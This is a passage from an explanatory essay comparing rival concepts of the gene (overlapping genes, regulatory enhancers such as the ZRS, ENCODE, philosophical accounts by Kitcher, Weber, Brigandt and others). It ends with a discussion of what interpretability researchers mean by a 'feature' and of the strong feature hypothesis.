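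Reading frames can overlap even though the codons within a single reading do not, because another ribosome can begin at a different start codon and read the same letters in another frame. If the codons in a single reading overlapped, each letter would belong to three of them. The sequence AUGGCA, for instance, would contain the codons AUG, UGG, GGC and GCA, and changing a letter in the middle of a message could alter three neighbouring amino acids. Mutations that replace one base normally alter only one amino acid, which is part of the evidence that ribosomes move three letters at a time.

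The DNA sequence ATGGCATGACC, with T in place of the U in RNA, can be read in two overlapping frames. Starting at letter 1, the codons are ATG, GCA and TGA, which encode methionine, alanine and a stop. Starting at letter 6, they are ATG and ACC, which encode methionine and threonine, the first two amino acids of a longer protein. The two readings share letters 6 to 9. The table shows the effects of three mutations.

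| Mutation | Reading from letter 1 | Reading from letter 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Met-Ala-stop | Met-Thr |
| Letter 4, G to A | Met-Thr-stop | Met-Thr |
| Letter 8, G to A | Met-Ala-stop | No start codon |
| Letter 7, T to C | Met-Ala-Arg, no stop | No start codon |

Changing letter 8 from G to A turns TGA into TAA. Both are stop codons, so the first product remains the same, but the start codon of the second becomes ATA and the second product disappears. A mutation at a letter that both genes use can therefore damage just one of them. If the change at letter 4 makes the first protein useless, the mutants at letters 4 and 8 would complement each other. The mutant at letter 7 would complement neither. Benzer's mutants with defects in both cistrons had damage that extended across the boundary between them, but here changing a single letter can damage both genes.

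ΦX174 has other overlaps. Gene B lies within gene A in a different frame, and a second starting point within A, in the same frame, produces a shorter protein called A*. Tessman and Tessman, in *The Genes of the Isometric Phages and Their Functions*, count nine genes and at least 16 gene products for ΦX174 and a close relative, and write that the concept of each gene as physically distinct from every other "has been shattered" for these phages. Whether A* counts as a tenth gene is partly convention. Biologists normally treat a second starting point in the same frame as part of the same gene, but lists of the phage's genes often include A* because the protein has a different function.

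An experiment that separated the overlapping genes of ΦX174 provides evidence that D and E are two genes rather than a single gene with two products. Researchers copied each overlapping gene, placed the copies side by side, and disabled the start codons of the originals. *A computational model for bacteriophage ϕX174 gene expression* (2024) reports that the altered phage could still reproduce, though less well than the normal one. It made more A* and less of the B and C proteins, and the cause of its lower fitness was unclear. Its survival shows that the genes can function without sharing DNA.

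According to *Origin, Evolution and Stability of Overlapping Genes in Viruses* (2021), overlapping genes give the phage ΦX174 15% more coding capacity than it would have if each stretch of DNA specified only one protein. The overlap also restricts evolution, because a change that improves one protein may damage the other.

Most overlaps reported in bacteria are only 1 or 4 base pairs long, according to *A Novel pH-Regulated, Unusual 603 bp Overlapping Protein Coding Gene pop*. The eleven-letter sequence above has a four-letter overlap, ATGA, in which the stop codon of one gene and the start codon of the next share two letters. An overlap this short can speed up translation, because a ribosome that finishes the first protein only has to slip back slightly to begin the second.

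Longer overlaps in bacteria are controversial. One example is *pop*, a gene from a disease-causing strain of *E. coli* that lies on the strand opposite another gene, *ompA*. Few such genes are known, perhaps partly because of the rules for listing them. According to *Three Novel Antisense Overlapping Genes in E. coli O157:H7 EDL933*, the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, which maintains one of the main public databases, explicitly ruled out two genes at the same place in a bacterial genome until 2021. We therefore can't use a database compiled under this rule to estimate how common overlaps are.

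Caution is also needed because long open reading frames can occur by chance. In a random sequence with equal numbers of all four bases, 61 of the 64 codons are not stops, so the chance of 200 codons in a row without a stop is (61/64)<sup>200</sup>, or about 1 in 15,000. A genome of 5.5 million base pairs would contain about 170,000 ATGs on its two strands, and we would expect about a dozen of them to start a run that long. Real genomes are not random, but the calculation shows why biologists also look for evidence that the cell makes and uses the protein. Only a few long overlaps in *E. coli* have passed such tests.

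Humans have overlapping genes too. The best known case is *CDKN2A*, a locus on chromosome 9 that is missing or damaged in many cancers. A locus is a place on a chromosome, however many genes it holds. Transcription can start at two points about 20,000 bases apart, each with its own first exon. Cells splice either first exon to the same second exon, but they read the second exon in a different frame in each case. The two proteins, p16 and ARF (which stands for "alternative reading frame"), therefore share no amino acid sequence. Both help prevent tumours, p16 by blocking enzymes that drive cell division and ARF by protecting p53, a protein that can stop damaged cells from dividing or make them die.

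In 1996, Manuel Serrano and his colleagues deleted the shared exons in mice, which removed both p16 and the mouse version of ARF. The mice developed tumours early, and researchers at first attributed this to the loss of p16, the better known protein. A year later, Takehiko Kamijo, Charles Sherr and their colleagues removed only ARF's own first exon, leaving p16 intact, and these mice also developed tumours. Later experiments that removed only p16 showed that it protects against tumours too. To separate the two functions, researchers had to stop treating the locus as a single gene with a single effect.

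Databases still list the locus under one gene name, whereas D and E in ΦX174 have separate names, even though in both cases cells make two unrelated proteins from shared DNA. Both cases contradict the assumption that each stretch of coding DNA belongs to only one gene.

### Regulatory elements

The question of where a gene ends predates these discoveries. It became pressing when François Jacob and Jacques Monod studied how *E. coli* digests lactose, which led to their 1961 model of gene regulation. The bacteria make large amounts of the necessary enzymes only when lactose is available. Of the three neighbouring genes involved, *lacZ* encodes the enzyme that splits lactose, *lacY* encodes a protein that brings it into the cell, and *lacA* encodes an enzyme with a lesser role. RNA polymerase copies all three into a single messenger RNA. Such a group of genes, together with its shared controls,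 is called an operon.

A fourth gene, *lacI*, specifies a repressor, a protein that binds to a short stretch of DNA called the operator. While bound, the repressor keeps RNA polymerase from transcribing the three genes. When lactose enters the cell, a molecule made from it binds to the repressor and changes the repressor's shape. The repressor then comes off the DNA, and transcription begins.

Jacob and Monod worked this out from mutants that make the enzymes even without lactose. To find out why, they used bacteria with a second copy of the lactose region on a small extra piece of DNA. The table shows the logic for *lacZ* when only the chromosome has a working copy of the gene.

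| Chromosome | Extra DNA | Working enzyme without lactose |
|---|---|---|
| Defective *lacI*, normal *lacZ* | None | Yes |
| Defective *lacI*, normal *lacZ* | Normal *lacI*, defective *lacZ* | No |
| Defective operator, normal *lacZ* | None | Yes |
| Defective operator, normal *lacZ* | Normal operator, defective *lacZ* | Yes |

A normal copy of *lacI* restores control even when it is on the extra DNA, because the repressor can travel through the cell and bind to either operator. Biologists call this acting in trans. A normal operator on the extra DNA does not affect the chromosome's copy of *lacZ*. The operator makes no product that could travel, so it acts only in cis, on the DNA molecule that contains it.

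This complicates the cis-trans test, which worked for Benzer because his mutants lacked products that another phage in the same cell could supply. Next to the operator is the promoter, the stretch of DNA where RNA polymerase binds. If a bacterium's chromosome lacks the promoter and its extra DNA has a mutation in *lacZ*, neither copy can produce the enzyme that *lacZ* encodes. The two defects therefore fail to complement each other and, by the test, belong to the same cistron. The same reasoning applies to a mutation in *lacY* or *lacA*, so the promoter would belong to three cistrons, even though mutations in *lacZ*, *lacY* and *lacA* complement one another. Gilbert's transcription unit would instead combine the three genes into one, because they share a messenger.

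Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated the lactose repressor in 1966, and in 1973 Gilbert and Allan Maxam worked out a sequence of 24 base pairs for the operator. In his Nobel lecture, *DNA Sequencing and Gene Structure* (1980), Gilbert compares biologists with DNA sequences to a child who can spell out the alphabet but understands only a few words on the page. The operator illustrates this difficulty, since its letters do not specify amino acids and Jacob and Monod had to study mutants to find out what it did.

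The lactose operator is close to the genes it affects, but many animal genes depend on enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase transcription when certain proteins bind to them and that can work from far away. One of the most distant known enhancers affects the human gene *SHH*, or *Sonic hedgehog*, whose protein helps lay out the body of an embryo. In a developing limb, cells on the little-finger side produce this protein, and its concentration helps determine which digits form where. The enhancer responsible, called the ZRS, is about 800 base pairs long and lies roughly a million bases from *SHH*, inside an intron of another gene, *LMBR1*.

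Researchers found it by studying people and mice with extra digits on the thumb side. The mutations mapped to *LMBR1*, so that gene seemed the likely cause. Laura Lettice, Robert Hill and their colleagues tested this in 2002 with a mutant mouse called Sasquatch, which has extra toes and a piece of foreign DNA in the same intron. They bred mice in which the Sasquatch mutation was on the same chromosome as a disabled copy of *Shh*, the mouse version of the gene. If the mutation worked through a product of *Lmbr1*, that product could have affected the normal copy of *Shh* on the partner chromosome, and the mice should still have had extra toes. Their toes were normal, which indicated that the mutation acts in cis, on the copy of *Shh* on its own chromosome, and not through *Lmbr1*, the gene it lies in.

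In 2005, Tomoko Sagai, Toshihiko Shiroishi and their colleagues deleted the enhancer from mice. The embryos produced no *Shh* messenger RNA in their limb buds and developed severely shortened limbs, but *Shh* still worked elsewhere in the body. This is strong evidence that the enhancer is necessary for the gene's role in limbs. Most biologists think the DNA folds to bring the enhancer near the start of the gene, but they do not fully understand how this increases transcription.

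The cis-trans test gives qualified support for counting the enhancer as part of *SHH*, because the result depends on the tissue. A mouse could have one chromosome that lacks the enhancer and a homologous chromosome that lacks *Shh*. In its limbs, the first chromosome's copy of *Shh* cannot be switched on and the second chromosome has no copy, so the defects fail to complement each other. In its brain, other enhancers can switch on the first chromosome's copy, so the defects do complement each other. The two mutations would therefore be in one cistron in the limbs and in two cistrons in the brain.

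If we assign the enhancer to a gene by transcription instead, it is part of *LMBR1*, because RNA polymerase copies it when transcribing that gene. The spliceosome then removes the copy with the rest of the intron. But the enhancer contributes nothing to the *LMBR1* protein, so this assignment doesn't reflect its only known function.

We could decide that a gene includes everything that acts on it in cis. That would explain how a person can inherit a limb malformation through *SHH* without a change in the protein's sequence. It would also explain some of the position effects that led Goldschmidt to doubt that separate genes exist, because moving a gene can separate it from its enhancers or bring it near those of another gene. But *SHH* would grow from about ten thousand bases to about a million and would include part of *LMBR1*, unless we left out the DNA in between and accepted a gene in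 scattered pieces. We would also have to decide how large an effect a stretch of DNA must have to count as part of the gene, since the surrounding DNA can slightly change transcription by affecting how the chromosome folds.

A gene defined without any regulatory elements is a tidier unit, but it may do nothing by itself. A copy of *lacZ* without a promoter still specifies the right amino acids, but the cell will not make the enzyme from it. In *Beyond the Gene* (2007), Evelyn Fox Keller and David Harel quote a definition that bioinformatics researchers agreed on after two days of debate. It describes a gene as a region of the genome "associated with regulatory regions", among other things. The phrase "associated with" leaves open whether those regions are part of the gene. Biologists can agree on what the ZRS does, which DNA it affects and in which tissues, and still disagree about where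 *SHH* ends. The assumption that every gene has a definite boundary fails here.

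## The rival concepts of the gene

Where *SHH* ends depends partly on what a biologist uses the word "gene" for. In *Genes in the Postgenomic Era*, Griffiths and Stotz (2006) describe three concepts that biologists now use side by side: the instrumental, the nominal and the postgenomic gene. The earlier concepts are often still the best tools for the problems that gave rise to them.

### Genes for traits

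An instrumental gene is anything on a chromosome that makes a difference to a trait and is inherited in a Mendelian pattern, whatever its sequence. Morgan took this view in his Nobel lecture, saying that genetic experiments would come out the same whether genes were real particles or fictions. Geneticists extended the idea to continuous traits such as height after Ronald Fisher's 1918 work. They treat such a trait as the effect of many genes that each contribute equally, and can make predictions without finding any of them.

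Breeders, population geneticists and medical geneticists who trace a disease through families still rely on this concept. In 1966 the evolutionary biologist George Williams defined a gene as whatever "segregates and recombines with appreciable frequency". The ZRS, an enhancer, meets this definition although it encodes no protein. Human chromosomes recombine at very roughly 1% per million bases, so crossing over separates the ZRS from *SHH* in about one egg or sperm cell in a hundred. Natural selection can therefore favour a variant of the ZRS without favouring any particular variant of *SHH*.

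The concept is weak because it specifies very little about what the DNA does. If researchers trace a psychiatric disorder to one region of a chromosome, their result is correct whether the cause is a coding sequence or an enhancer. The effect of an instrumental gene also depends on the rest of the genome. Portin and Wilkins mention a dominant human gene whose carriers had different abnormalities of the upper incisors, although they had all inherited their copies from the same ancestor. Some lacked the teeth, while others had peg-shaped or very narrow ones.

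The philosopher Lenny Moss calls a gene of this kind a gene-P, where P can stand for "phenotype" or "prediction". He contrasts it with the gene-D, a known DNA sequence that an organism uses as a resource in development. *SHH* is a gene-D, because embryos use its protein in the limbs, the brain and elsewhere, and it isn't "for" any single trait. Moss argues that it is a mistake to merge the two concepts. A variant may predict blue eyes, and a DNA sequence may serve as a template for a protein, but this doesn't mean that any gene contains instructions for making blue eyes. Often the variant that predicts a trait fails to produce something.

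Moss's distinction guards against this mistake, but the same DNA can be studied as either kind of gene. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marcel Weber found that fruit fly geneticists usually begin with a gene-P. They map a difference between flies, isolate the DNA responsible, and then study the same locus as a gene-D. The gene-D concept also doesn't specify how much of the surrounding DNA to count as part of the gene.

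### Genes in databases

A nominal gene is a stretch of DNA that biologists list as a gene because it resembles the standard protein-coding or RNA genes. The philosopher Richard Burian introduced the term. Nominal genes let scientists in different fields be sure they are discussing the same sequence, and researchers who compare the genomes of different species depend on them.

But resemblance is a loose criterion. Thomas Fogle, whose argument Griffiths and Stotz adopt, holds that annotators (the people and programs that mark genes on a sequence) work from a stereotype. A typical gene has an open reading frame, a promoter, and transcripts with fairly similar functions. Annotators have no theory for weighing these features when they conflict. In trans-splicing, they may count scattered DNA as one gene because it yields a single product. When a cell copies a gene and a neighbouring pseudogene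 (a disabled copy of a gene) into one RNA, they may still count the two separately because of their familiar structure.

The difficulty of defining a gene became practical when geneticists bet on the number of human genes in a contest called Gene Sweepstake. The organisers needed a rule for counting, and their choice of rule could affect who won. They at first defined a gene as a set of transcripts connected by shared exons. Under the contest's rules, alternatively spliced transcripts belonged to the same gene even if they produced different proteins.

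Official definitions are even looser. In 2002 the organisation that names human genes defined a gene as "a DNA segment that contributes to phenotype/function", and added that when no function is known, a gene can be identified by its sequence, its transcription or its resemblance to other genes. The ZRS would be a gene under this definition because it contributes to the phenotype, but annotators do not treat it as an ordinary gene.

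### Genes as templates and genes as processes

Griffiths and Stotz use the term "postgenomic gene" for the DNA sequences that together serve as a template for a product, even if they are scattered or shared with other genes. They describe these genes as things an organism can do with its genome. The concept suits researchers who study how cells select, join and edit pieces of RNA, since it lets them start from a product and work back to the DNA.

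Griffiths and Stotz developed this view partly in reply to the philosopher Kenneth Waters. For Waters, a gene is always a gene for a particular linear sequence in a particular product, made in a particular cellular context. He acknowledges that a cell needs much besides DNA to make a protein, but gives DNA a special role because differences between protein sequences result from differences in DNA. Griffiths and Stotz object that this explanation often fails in organisms with RNA splicing and editing. For example, because *APOB* RNA is edited, the liver and the intestine make different proteins from identical DNA.

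The example supports them on differences between tissues, but much of Waters's view still holds. *APOB* and *SHH* have different products mainly because their DNA differs. How special DNA is therefore depends on which products we compare.

The flexibility of the postgenomic gene is also its main drawback. Griffiths and Stotz accept that biologists can often divide the same DNA into genes in several equally legitimate ways, with different numbers of genes and different boundaries. The concept therefore provides no method for listing the genes of a newly sequenced organism.

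Eva Neumann-Held went further and proposed that "gene" should refer to the whole recurring process by which cells produce a particular polypeptide at particular times and places. This "process molecular gene" includes the DNA and the proteins and other factors that determine which parts of the DNA cells use. An embryo's production of SHH protein would be a gene in this sense, and the ZRS would be part of it.

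Portin and Wilkins object that Neumann-Held's concept leaves out genes whose only product is RNA and does not address heredity, the reason the word "gene" was coined. Neumann-Held could fix the first omission by allowing RNA products. The second is more serious, because geneticists use crosses and family studies to track differences in DNA from one generation to the next, and calling the whole process a gene leaves them without a word for what they track. It is also hard to say where such a process begins, since every protein that takes part in it is the result of an earlier process.

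### What the ENCODE pilot found

The Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE), a project that began in 2003, aims to identify all the functional elements in the human genome. Its pilot phase covered 1% of the genome. In *What is a gene, post-ENCODE?*, Gerstein, Bruce and colleagues (2007) review the results and use them to argue for a new definition of the gene.

Much of the evidence came from tiling arrays, which are surfaces covered with short pieces of DNA that together represent a whole region of the genome. RNA from a cell sticks to the pieces that match it, so researchers can detect transcription without deciding beforehand where the genes are. They found that cells transcribe most of the DNA in the regions studied. Known genes accounted for only about half of the RNA that remained after splicing.

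In other experiments, researchers looked for the points where transcription starts at 399 well-known protein-coding loci in 12 tissues. In more than half of the loci, they found at least one starting point upstream of the known one. Some of these points were more than 100,000 bases away, and some transcripts began two or three genes upstream. Many of the long transcripts still encoded the same protein as the short ones and differed only in their untranslated regions, the parts of a messenger RNA before the start codon and after the stop codon.

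The pilot also found regulatory elements that, like the ZRS, lie inside transcribed regions and closer to other genes than to the ones they affect. A comparison of species suggested that much of the important DNA lies outside coding sequences. Changes to a sequence that evolution has preserved are probably harmful, and only 40% of the preserved bases were in the exons of protein-coding genes, including the untranslated regions. About another 20% overlapped with regulatory regions that experiments had identified, and the remaining 40% had no known role.

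These results show that transcription is widespread, but not that all of it matters to the cell. The amount of transcription that a tiling array detects depends on the signal threshold and on the program that divides the DNA into transcribed and untranscribed stretches. Maps from different experiments sometimes overlapped very little, partly because the researchers used different tissues. Cells also transcribe up to a fifth of pseudogenes, most of which have lost their original function. The evidence from preserved sequences is a better guide to function because it does not depend on transcription.

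### A union of sequences

If a gene were defined as a group of overlapping transcripts, the long transcripts would merge large parts of chromosomes into single genes. Gerstein and colleagues therefore grouped DNA by its final products and defined the gene as "a union of genomic sequences encoding a coherent set of potentially overlapping functional products".

To apply this definition, a biologist marks the DNA that encodes each functional protein and RNA made from a region. If the DNA marked for two proteins overlaps, both proteins belong to one gene, which consists of all the DNA marked for either. The word "coherent" means that a protein and a functional RNA never share a gene, even if the same DNA encodes both.

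Gerstein and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary region that produces five proteins and one functional RNA. Several of the proteins use different combinations of the segments A, B and C, and each segment appears in at least two of them, so A, B and C form one gene. Two other proteins come from segments D and E. Their messenger RNAs share an untranslated region, but D and E do not overlap, so they are two genes. The functional RNA comes from segments X and Y, which overlap with A and E but together count as a fourth gene because their product is RNA.

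This definition excludes introns and untranslated regions unless they encode a functional product of their own. It also excludes regulatory regions, which Gerstein and colleagues call "gene-associated". They argue that the genes in an operon share a promoter and an operator, yet nobody treats their proteins as alternative products of one gene. They add that one regulatory region can affect several genes and one gene can depend on many regulatory regions. Excluding regulatory regions avoids the question of whether *SHH* stretches across a million bases.

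Under this exclusion, however, a person with a change in the ZRS can inherit extra digits even though every gene, in the new sense, is normal. Genes in this sense therefore do not account for some of the heritable differences that geneticists introduced the concept to explain.

The rule for overlaps also has odd consequences. Gerstein and colleagues apply it to *CDKN2A*, whose two proteins share DNA but no amino acid sequence, and count one gene because they reason that a mutation in the shared DNA would affect both proteins. But some mutations change the amino acid in one reading frame and not in the other. The rule would also merge genes D and E of the phage ΦX174, which geneticists had distinguished by complementation before anyone knew that they overlapped. That would conflict with a stated aim of the definition, which was that whatever biologists used to call a gene should remain one.

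Fused proteins create a similar problem. Portin and Wilkins cite an estimate that cells can transcribe at least 4–5% of neighbouring gene pairs in the human genome into a single RNA. Suppose one gene has the coding segments A and B, its neighbour has C and D, and a fused RNA encodes a protein from B and C. If this protein has a function, it overlaps with the products of both genes, and the union is A, B, C and D. Discovering the protein would reduce the number of genes from two to one.

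The gene count depends on which products are functional. Gerstein and colleagues admit that they have replaced the question "what is a gene?" with "what is a function?", and that it is almost impossible to prove that a product has no function. Their definition would give a clear count if there were a complete list of functional products, but no such list exists.

### Three test cases

The table applies the concepts to two genes and an enhancer from the discussion of splicing, overlaps and regulation. For *Dscam1*, it uses the standard figure of 38,016 possible messenger RNAs.

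| Concept | *CDKN2A* | *Dscam1* | ZRS | Where the gene ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental gene (gene-P) | Usually one | One | One | Where changes stop affecting the trait |
| Nominal gene | One | One | None | At the outer ends of the listed transcripts |
| Postgenomic gene | One or two | Between one and 38,016 | None | At the edges of each template segment |
| Union of sequences (Gerstein and colleagues) | One | One | None | At the edges of each coding segment |
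| Process molecular gene | Two | Up to 38,016 | None, but part of the process that makes SHH protein | Nowhere on the DNA |

Under the instrumental concept, the number of genes counted at *CDKN2A* depends on the experiment. Its two alternative first exons are about 20,000 bases apart, so at the average human rate, crossing over would separate them in only about one in 5,000 egg or sperm cells. Researchers studying inheritance in families would therefore almost always find one unit. Researchers who disabled p16 and ARF separately in mice found two units.

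According to Griffiths and Stotz, biologists usually list a stretch of DNA as two overlapping genes when its products are very different, and as one gene with alternative splicing when they are similar. *CDKN2A* is an exception because it has a single database entry even though its two proteins are unrelated.

The postgenomic count of genes for *Dscam1* depends on whether a researcher is interested in one protein or the whole family. Each protein's template consists of 24 of the 115 exons, and any two templates share at least the 20 constant exons. A biologist who wants to know how neurons recognise their own branches would have little use for counting thousands of separate genes.

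The nominal gene and the union of sequences give the same counts in all three cases, but they differ on boundaries. The database entry for *LMBR1* extends across its introns, so it includes the ZRS. Under Gerstein and colleagues' definition, *LMBR1* consists only of its coding segments, and the ZRS is not part of any gene.

### What annotators and biologists do

GENCODE, the project that produced the gene annotation for ENCODE, kept using the nominal gene. Its curators found that additional evidence hardly changed the number of protein-coding loci but steadily increased the number of transcripts for each. By 2007 they had annotated an average of 5.4 transcripts per locus. The estimated number of human protein-coding genes was then about 21,000, and more recent GENCODE releases list slightly fewer than 20,000. The count has stayed fairly stable because curators usually add a new transcript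 to an existing gene.

Short reading frames outside the known coding sequences test this practice. Researchers can find them by sequencing the fragments of RNA that ribosomes cover during translation. In 2022 GENCODE and its partners published a catalogue of 7,264 such reading frames in humans. They kept it separate from the list of protein-coding genes because a cell may translate a sequence without using the product. Counting each reading frame as a gene would have lengthened that list by more than a third.

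Biologists outside the databases also differ in what they mean by "gene". Karola Stotz, Paul Griffiths and Rob Knight surveyed biologists at the University of Sydney and published the results in 2004. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, respondents who identified with different subfields preferred different concepts of the gene. A survey at one university can show that such differences exist, but it is weak evidence of how common they are.

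The meanings of related terms vary too. In early 2005, Griffiths and Stotz found 26 definitions of "exon" through Google. Sixteen restricted exons to sequences that encode protein, five allowed them in untranslated regions, and five were unclear. Griffiths and Stotz suggest that the wider meaning was spreading because more biologists had begun to study RNA for its own sake.

### What the plurality means

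Burian argues that scientists who attach different meanings to "gene" can still refer to the same things rather than talk past each other. As evidence, he cites William Bateson, an early champion of Mendel, who rejected the theory that genes are parts of chromosomes but could still argue about it with Morgan's group. Burian thinks a loose description such as "whatever causes these inherited differences" can keep the subject the same while theories about it change.

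Philip Kitcher gave a more detailed account in 1982. He notes that speakers can fix what a word refers to by giving a description, following the established usage of experts, or pointing to something they are handling in an experiment. The reference potential of "gene" is all the ways scientists can fix its reference at a given time. Mendelians may have picked out parts of chromosomes that can make a difference to a trait, while molecular biologists picked out templates for functional molecules. Kitcher allows that both are natural kinds, and he holds that the reference potential has improved because scientists have abandoned ways of referring that failed or picked out kinds they no longer consider important.

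The claim of improvement is open to question because it uses current molecular biology as the standard. The ZRS fits the Mendelian description of a gene but not the molecular one. Excluding it makes the concept tidier for someone who studies proteins, but not for a doctor trying to explain a child's extra digits. Kitcher himself later wrote that a gene is whatever a competent biologist chooses to call one. This definition fits the varied ways biologists use the word, but if competent biologists cannot misapply it, it is hard to see how their usage could improve.

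Weber argues that the reference of "gene" floats, having shifted repeatedly as geneticists adopted new techniques and new organisms. He attributes this to the genetic material itself. It contains real groups of things with common causal powers, but because evolution produces variation, it can be divided into such groups in more than one way, and different methods pick out different groups. His view resembles Dupré's promiscuous realism, but he also gives a reason why living things in particular should have so many overlapping divisions.

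A theory of this kind needs a way to distinguish a shift in reference from a mistake. The researchers who at first explained the tumours in the *CDKN2A* mice by p16 alone had overlooked ARF. If we described them as referring to a larger gene that included both, their later correction would look like a change of subject, when in fact they had learned something. Weber can answer that classical and molecular methods often identify the same DNA, as in his fruit fly cases, which gives researchers enough common ground to correct each other. This answer is weaker where the methods identify different DNA, as with the ZRS.

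Ingo Brigandt focuses less on what a concept refers to than on what scientists use it for. In his account, a concept has a reference, a role in inference and an epistemic goal, the kind of knowledge scientists pursue with it. Classical geneticists used the gene concept to predict patterns of inheritance, while molecular geneticists use it to explain how DNA contributes to making RNA and protein. Brigandt considers it rational to revise a concept if the new version serves its epistemic goal better.

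In *How Are Biology Concepts Used and Transformed?*, Brigandt shows that a goal can also determine how precise a concept must be. Biologists disagree about what counts as an evolutionary novelty, such as the first limbs with digits. He considers this disagreement harmless because the concept mainly serves to direct research towards the origin of new structures, rather than to sort traits into two groups. A concept meant for classification does need an accurate definition. By this standard, a database needs a precise boundary for the gene *SHH*, while a laboratory that studies *SHH* in limbs can leave the boundary vague.

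However, a concept can serve a goal without describing a real unit. Brigandt's chapter gives the example of the "living fossil". By one proposed criterion, a living fossil is a group of organisms that scientists knew from fossils before they found it alive. This criterion describes the order of two discoveries, not the organisms themselves, yet he thinks the concept can guide useful research. His account explains why biologists keep several gene concepts, but it leaves open whether any of them refers to a natural kind. It also needs a further argument to explain when changing the goal itself is rational.

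Bellazzi (2023), in *The Gene as a Natural Kind*, argues that the molecular gene is a natural kind. She adopts the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi's criteria, which hold that a natural kind appears in our best scientific theories, supports inferences from one member to another, and is a node in a causal network, meaning that its central properties cause further properties and its members affect other things in regular ways. For Bellazzi, a gene consists of nucleic acid that cells can transcribe, or that is involved in transcription, and that encodes a particular product.

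Her main example is the yeast gene *DCS2*, whose protein helps regulate the cell's response to heat. The gene is at the same place on chromosome XV in different yeast cells and does the same job in each. Humans and mice have related genes. Biologists can therefore predict what the gene will do in a cell they have not examined, and the prediction works because the sequence plays a causal role in making the protein.

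This is good evidence that *DCS2* is a well-founded unit, but weaker evidence about genes in general. Bellazzi carries over two properties from one gene to another, being made of nucleic acid and encoding a product, both already in her definition. The more informative predictions, about heat and chromosome XV, apply to *DCS2* and not to *SHH*. By comparison, a chemist who knows only that a sample is gold can predict its melting point, which need not be part of the definition of gold.

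Bellazzi also leaves the boundaries of the gene to scientific practice. She lists four models: the transcribed region with neighbouring sequences that help in transcription, the transcribed region alone, its exons, or only its coding exons. This does not refute her, because a natural kind can have vague boundaries, but it means that the gene could be a natural kind even if there is no fact about where *SHH* ends. She also makes her argument conditional on Khalidi's criteria and sets the Mendelian gene aside.

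Tudor Baetu defends gene concepts based on sequence. He argues that if we can identify a gene only after finding its product, we overlook the signals in the DNA itself that guide the cell. Researchers can use splice sites and similar features to identify where the cell may cut and join an RNA, so one sequence can be a single gene with several possible outcomes. He describes genes as modular sets of instructions for the cell's machinery. His view fits the work of annotators, who have to mark genes whose products nobody has studied.

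However, the same signals have different effects in different cells. The sequence of *APOB* contains the site that the editing enzyme recognises, but it does not determine whether a cell has the enzyme. Baetu can reply that instructions may include conditions, such as "edit here if the enzyme is present". This reply defends looking for genes in the sequence, but it does not give annotators a reliable way to tell which sequences cells use, since splice sites and open reading frames also occur by chance.

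Portin and Wilkins are less willing to accept several concepts of the gene. They consider it unsatisfactory that the central term of genetics has no agreed meaning, and they think the confusion encourages the public to believe in single genes "for" conditions such as schizophrenia. They propose defining a gene as a DNA sequence, not necessarily continuous, that specifies one or more RNAs or proteins and works within a gene regulatory network. This definition makes explicit that no gene acts alone, since the genes in such a network switch one another on and off through their products. Some control other genes, while others, such as those for haemoglobin, are the network's final outputs.

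Portin and Wilkins call their wording slightly cumbersome and invite others to improve it. A more serious problem is that their definition excludes anything known only by its effect on a trait, until someone finds the RNA or protein it specifies. Purely regulatory elements count only as parts of genes, so the ZRS would presumably belong to *SHH*, although it does not specify the SHH protein. Yet they argue that medical genetics, breeding and population genetics need the word "gene" for units known only by their effects. If those fields keep using it that way, the new definition will exist alongside the instrumental gene rather than replace it.

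## What researchers mean by a feature

Interpretability researchers use "feature" for several things, much as biologists do with "gene". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions in activation space and the nodes of a circuit (a part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour) among the things the word may refer to. It attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level for analysing a network. We need to know which one a researcher means before we can ask whether features are stable.

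### Definitions in use

Most current definitions go back to 2022, when Elhage and colleagues wanted a word for the properties that neurons seemed to respond to, such as the colour red or a curve to the left. They first considered calling any function of the input a feature. But under that definition "cat plus car" is a feature just as "cat" and "car" are, even though it looks like a mixture of the two.

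They also considered defining a feature as a property of the input that people can understand. This definition would exclude properties people have yet to discover. If AlphaFold, a network that predicts the structure of proteins, relied on an unknown chemical pattern, that pattern would become a feature only when a chemist recognised it. The definition is still common. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) describes features as human-interpretable properties that a model's activations encode.

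Elhage and colleagues preferred a third definition, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Curves qualify because curve-detecting neurons appear in many vision models. If a property shares its neurons with others in today's networks, calling it a feature assumes that a larger network would separate them. They called this definition slightly circular and advised against settling on any definition too early. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) objects that nobody knows when a network is sufficiently large. A larger network might also divide things differently, with a neuron for each breed of dog and none for dogs in general.

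In the same paper, they wrote that networks *represent* features as directions. Other papers, such as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), now say that features *are* directions, which makes a feature part of the model rather than something in the input.

In 2024 Bereska and Gavves defined features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. They compared features to the cells of an organism. They did not require features to make sense to people, partly because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a network through changes too small for people to see. Some researchers think these changes exploit patterns that are useful to the network but meaningless to people.

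Finally, many papers call the latents of an SAE features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) does so openly, but elsewhere this usage can make it unclear what an experiment has shown. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, compares 100 random features of its model Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons and finds the features easier to interpret on average. These features are latents from an SAE with about a million entries. This is good evidence that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, but a separate experiment would be needed to show that the model uses those latents. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) avoids the problem by listing "feature" and "SAE feature" as separate terms in its glossary.

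### The strong feature hypothesis

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith reconstructs and criticises a view that combines several of these definitions. He begins with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. In its weak form, the hypothesis is that some or many of the features a network uses have their own directions, and in its strong form, that all or the vast majority do.

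Researchers often also assume that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If this assumption and the strong version are both true, an activation consists entirely of sparse features, each with its own direction and a simple meaning, and a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely. This is the strong feature hypothesis. Smith is unsure how many researchers would defend it outright, but thinks some research plans depend on it, such as the plan to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking whether any are dangerous.

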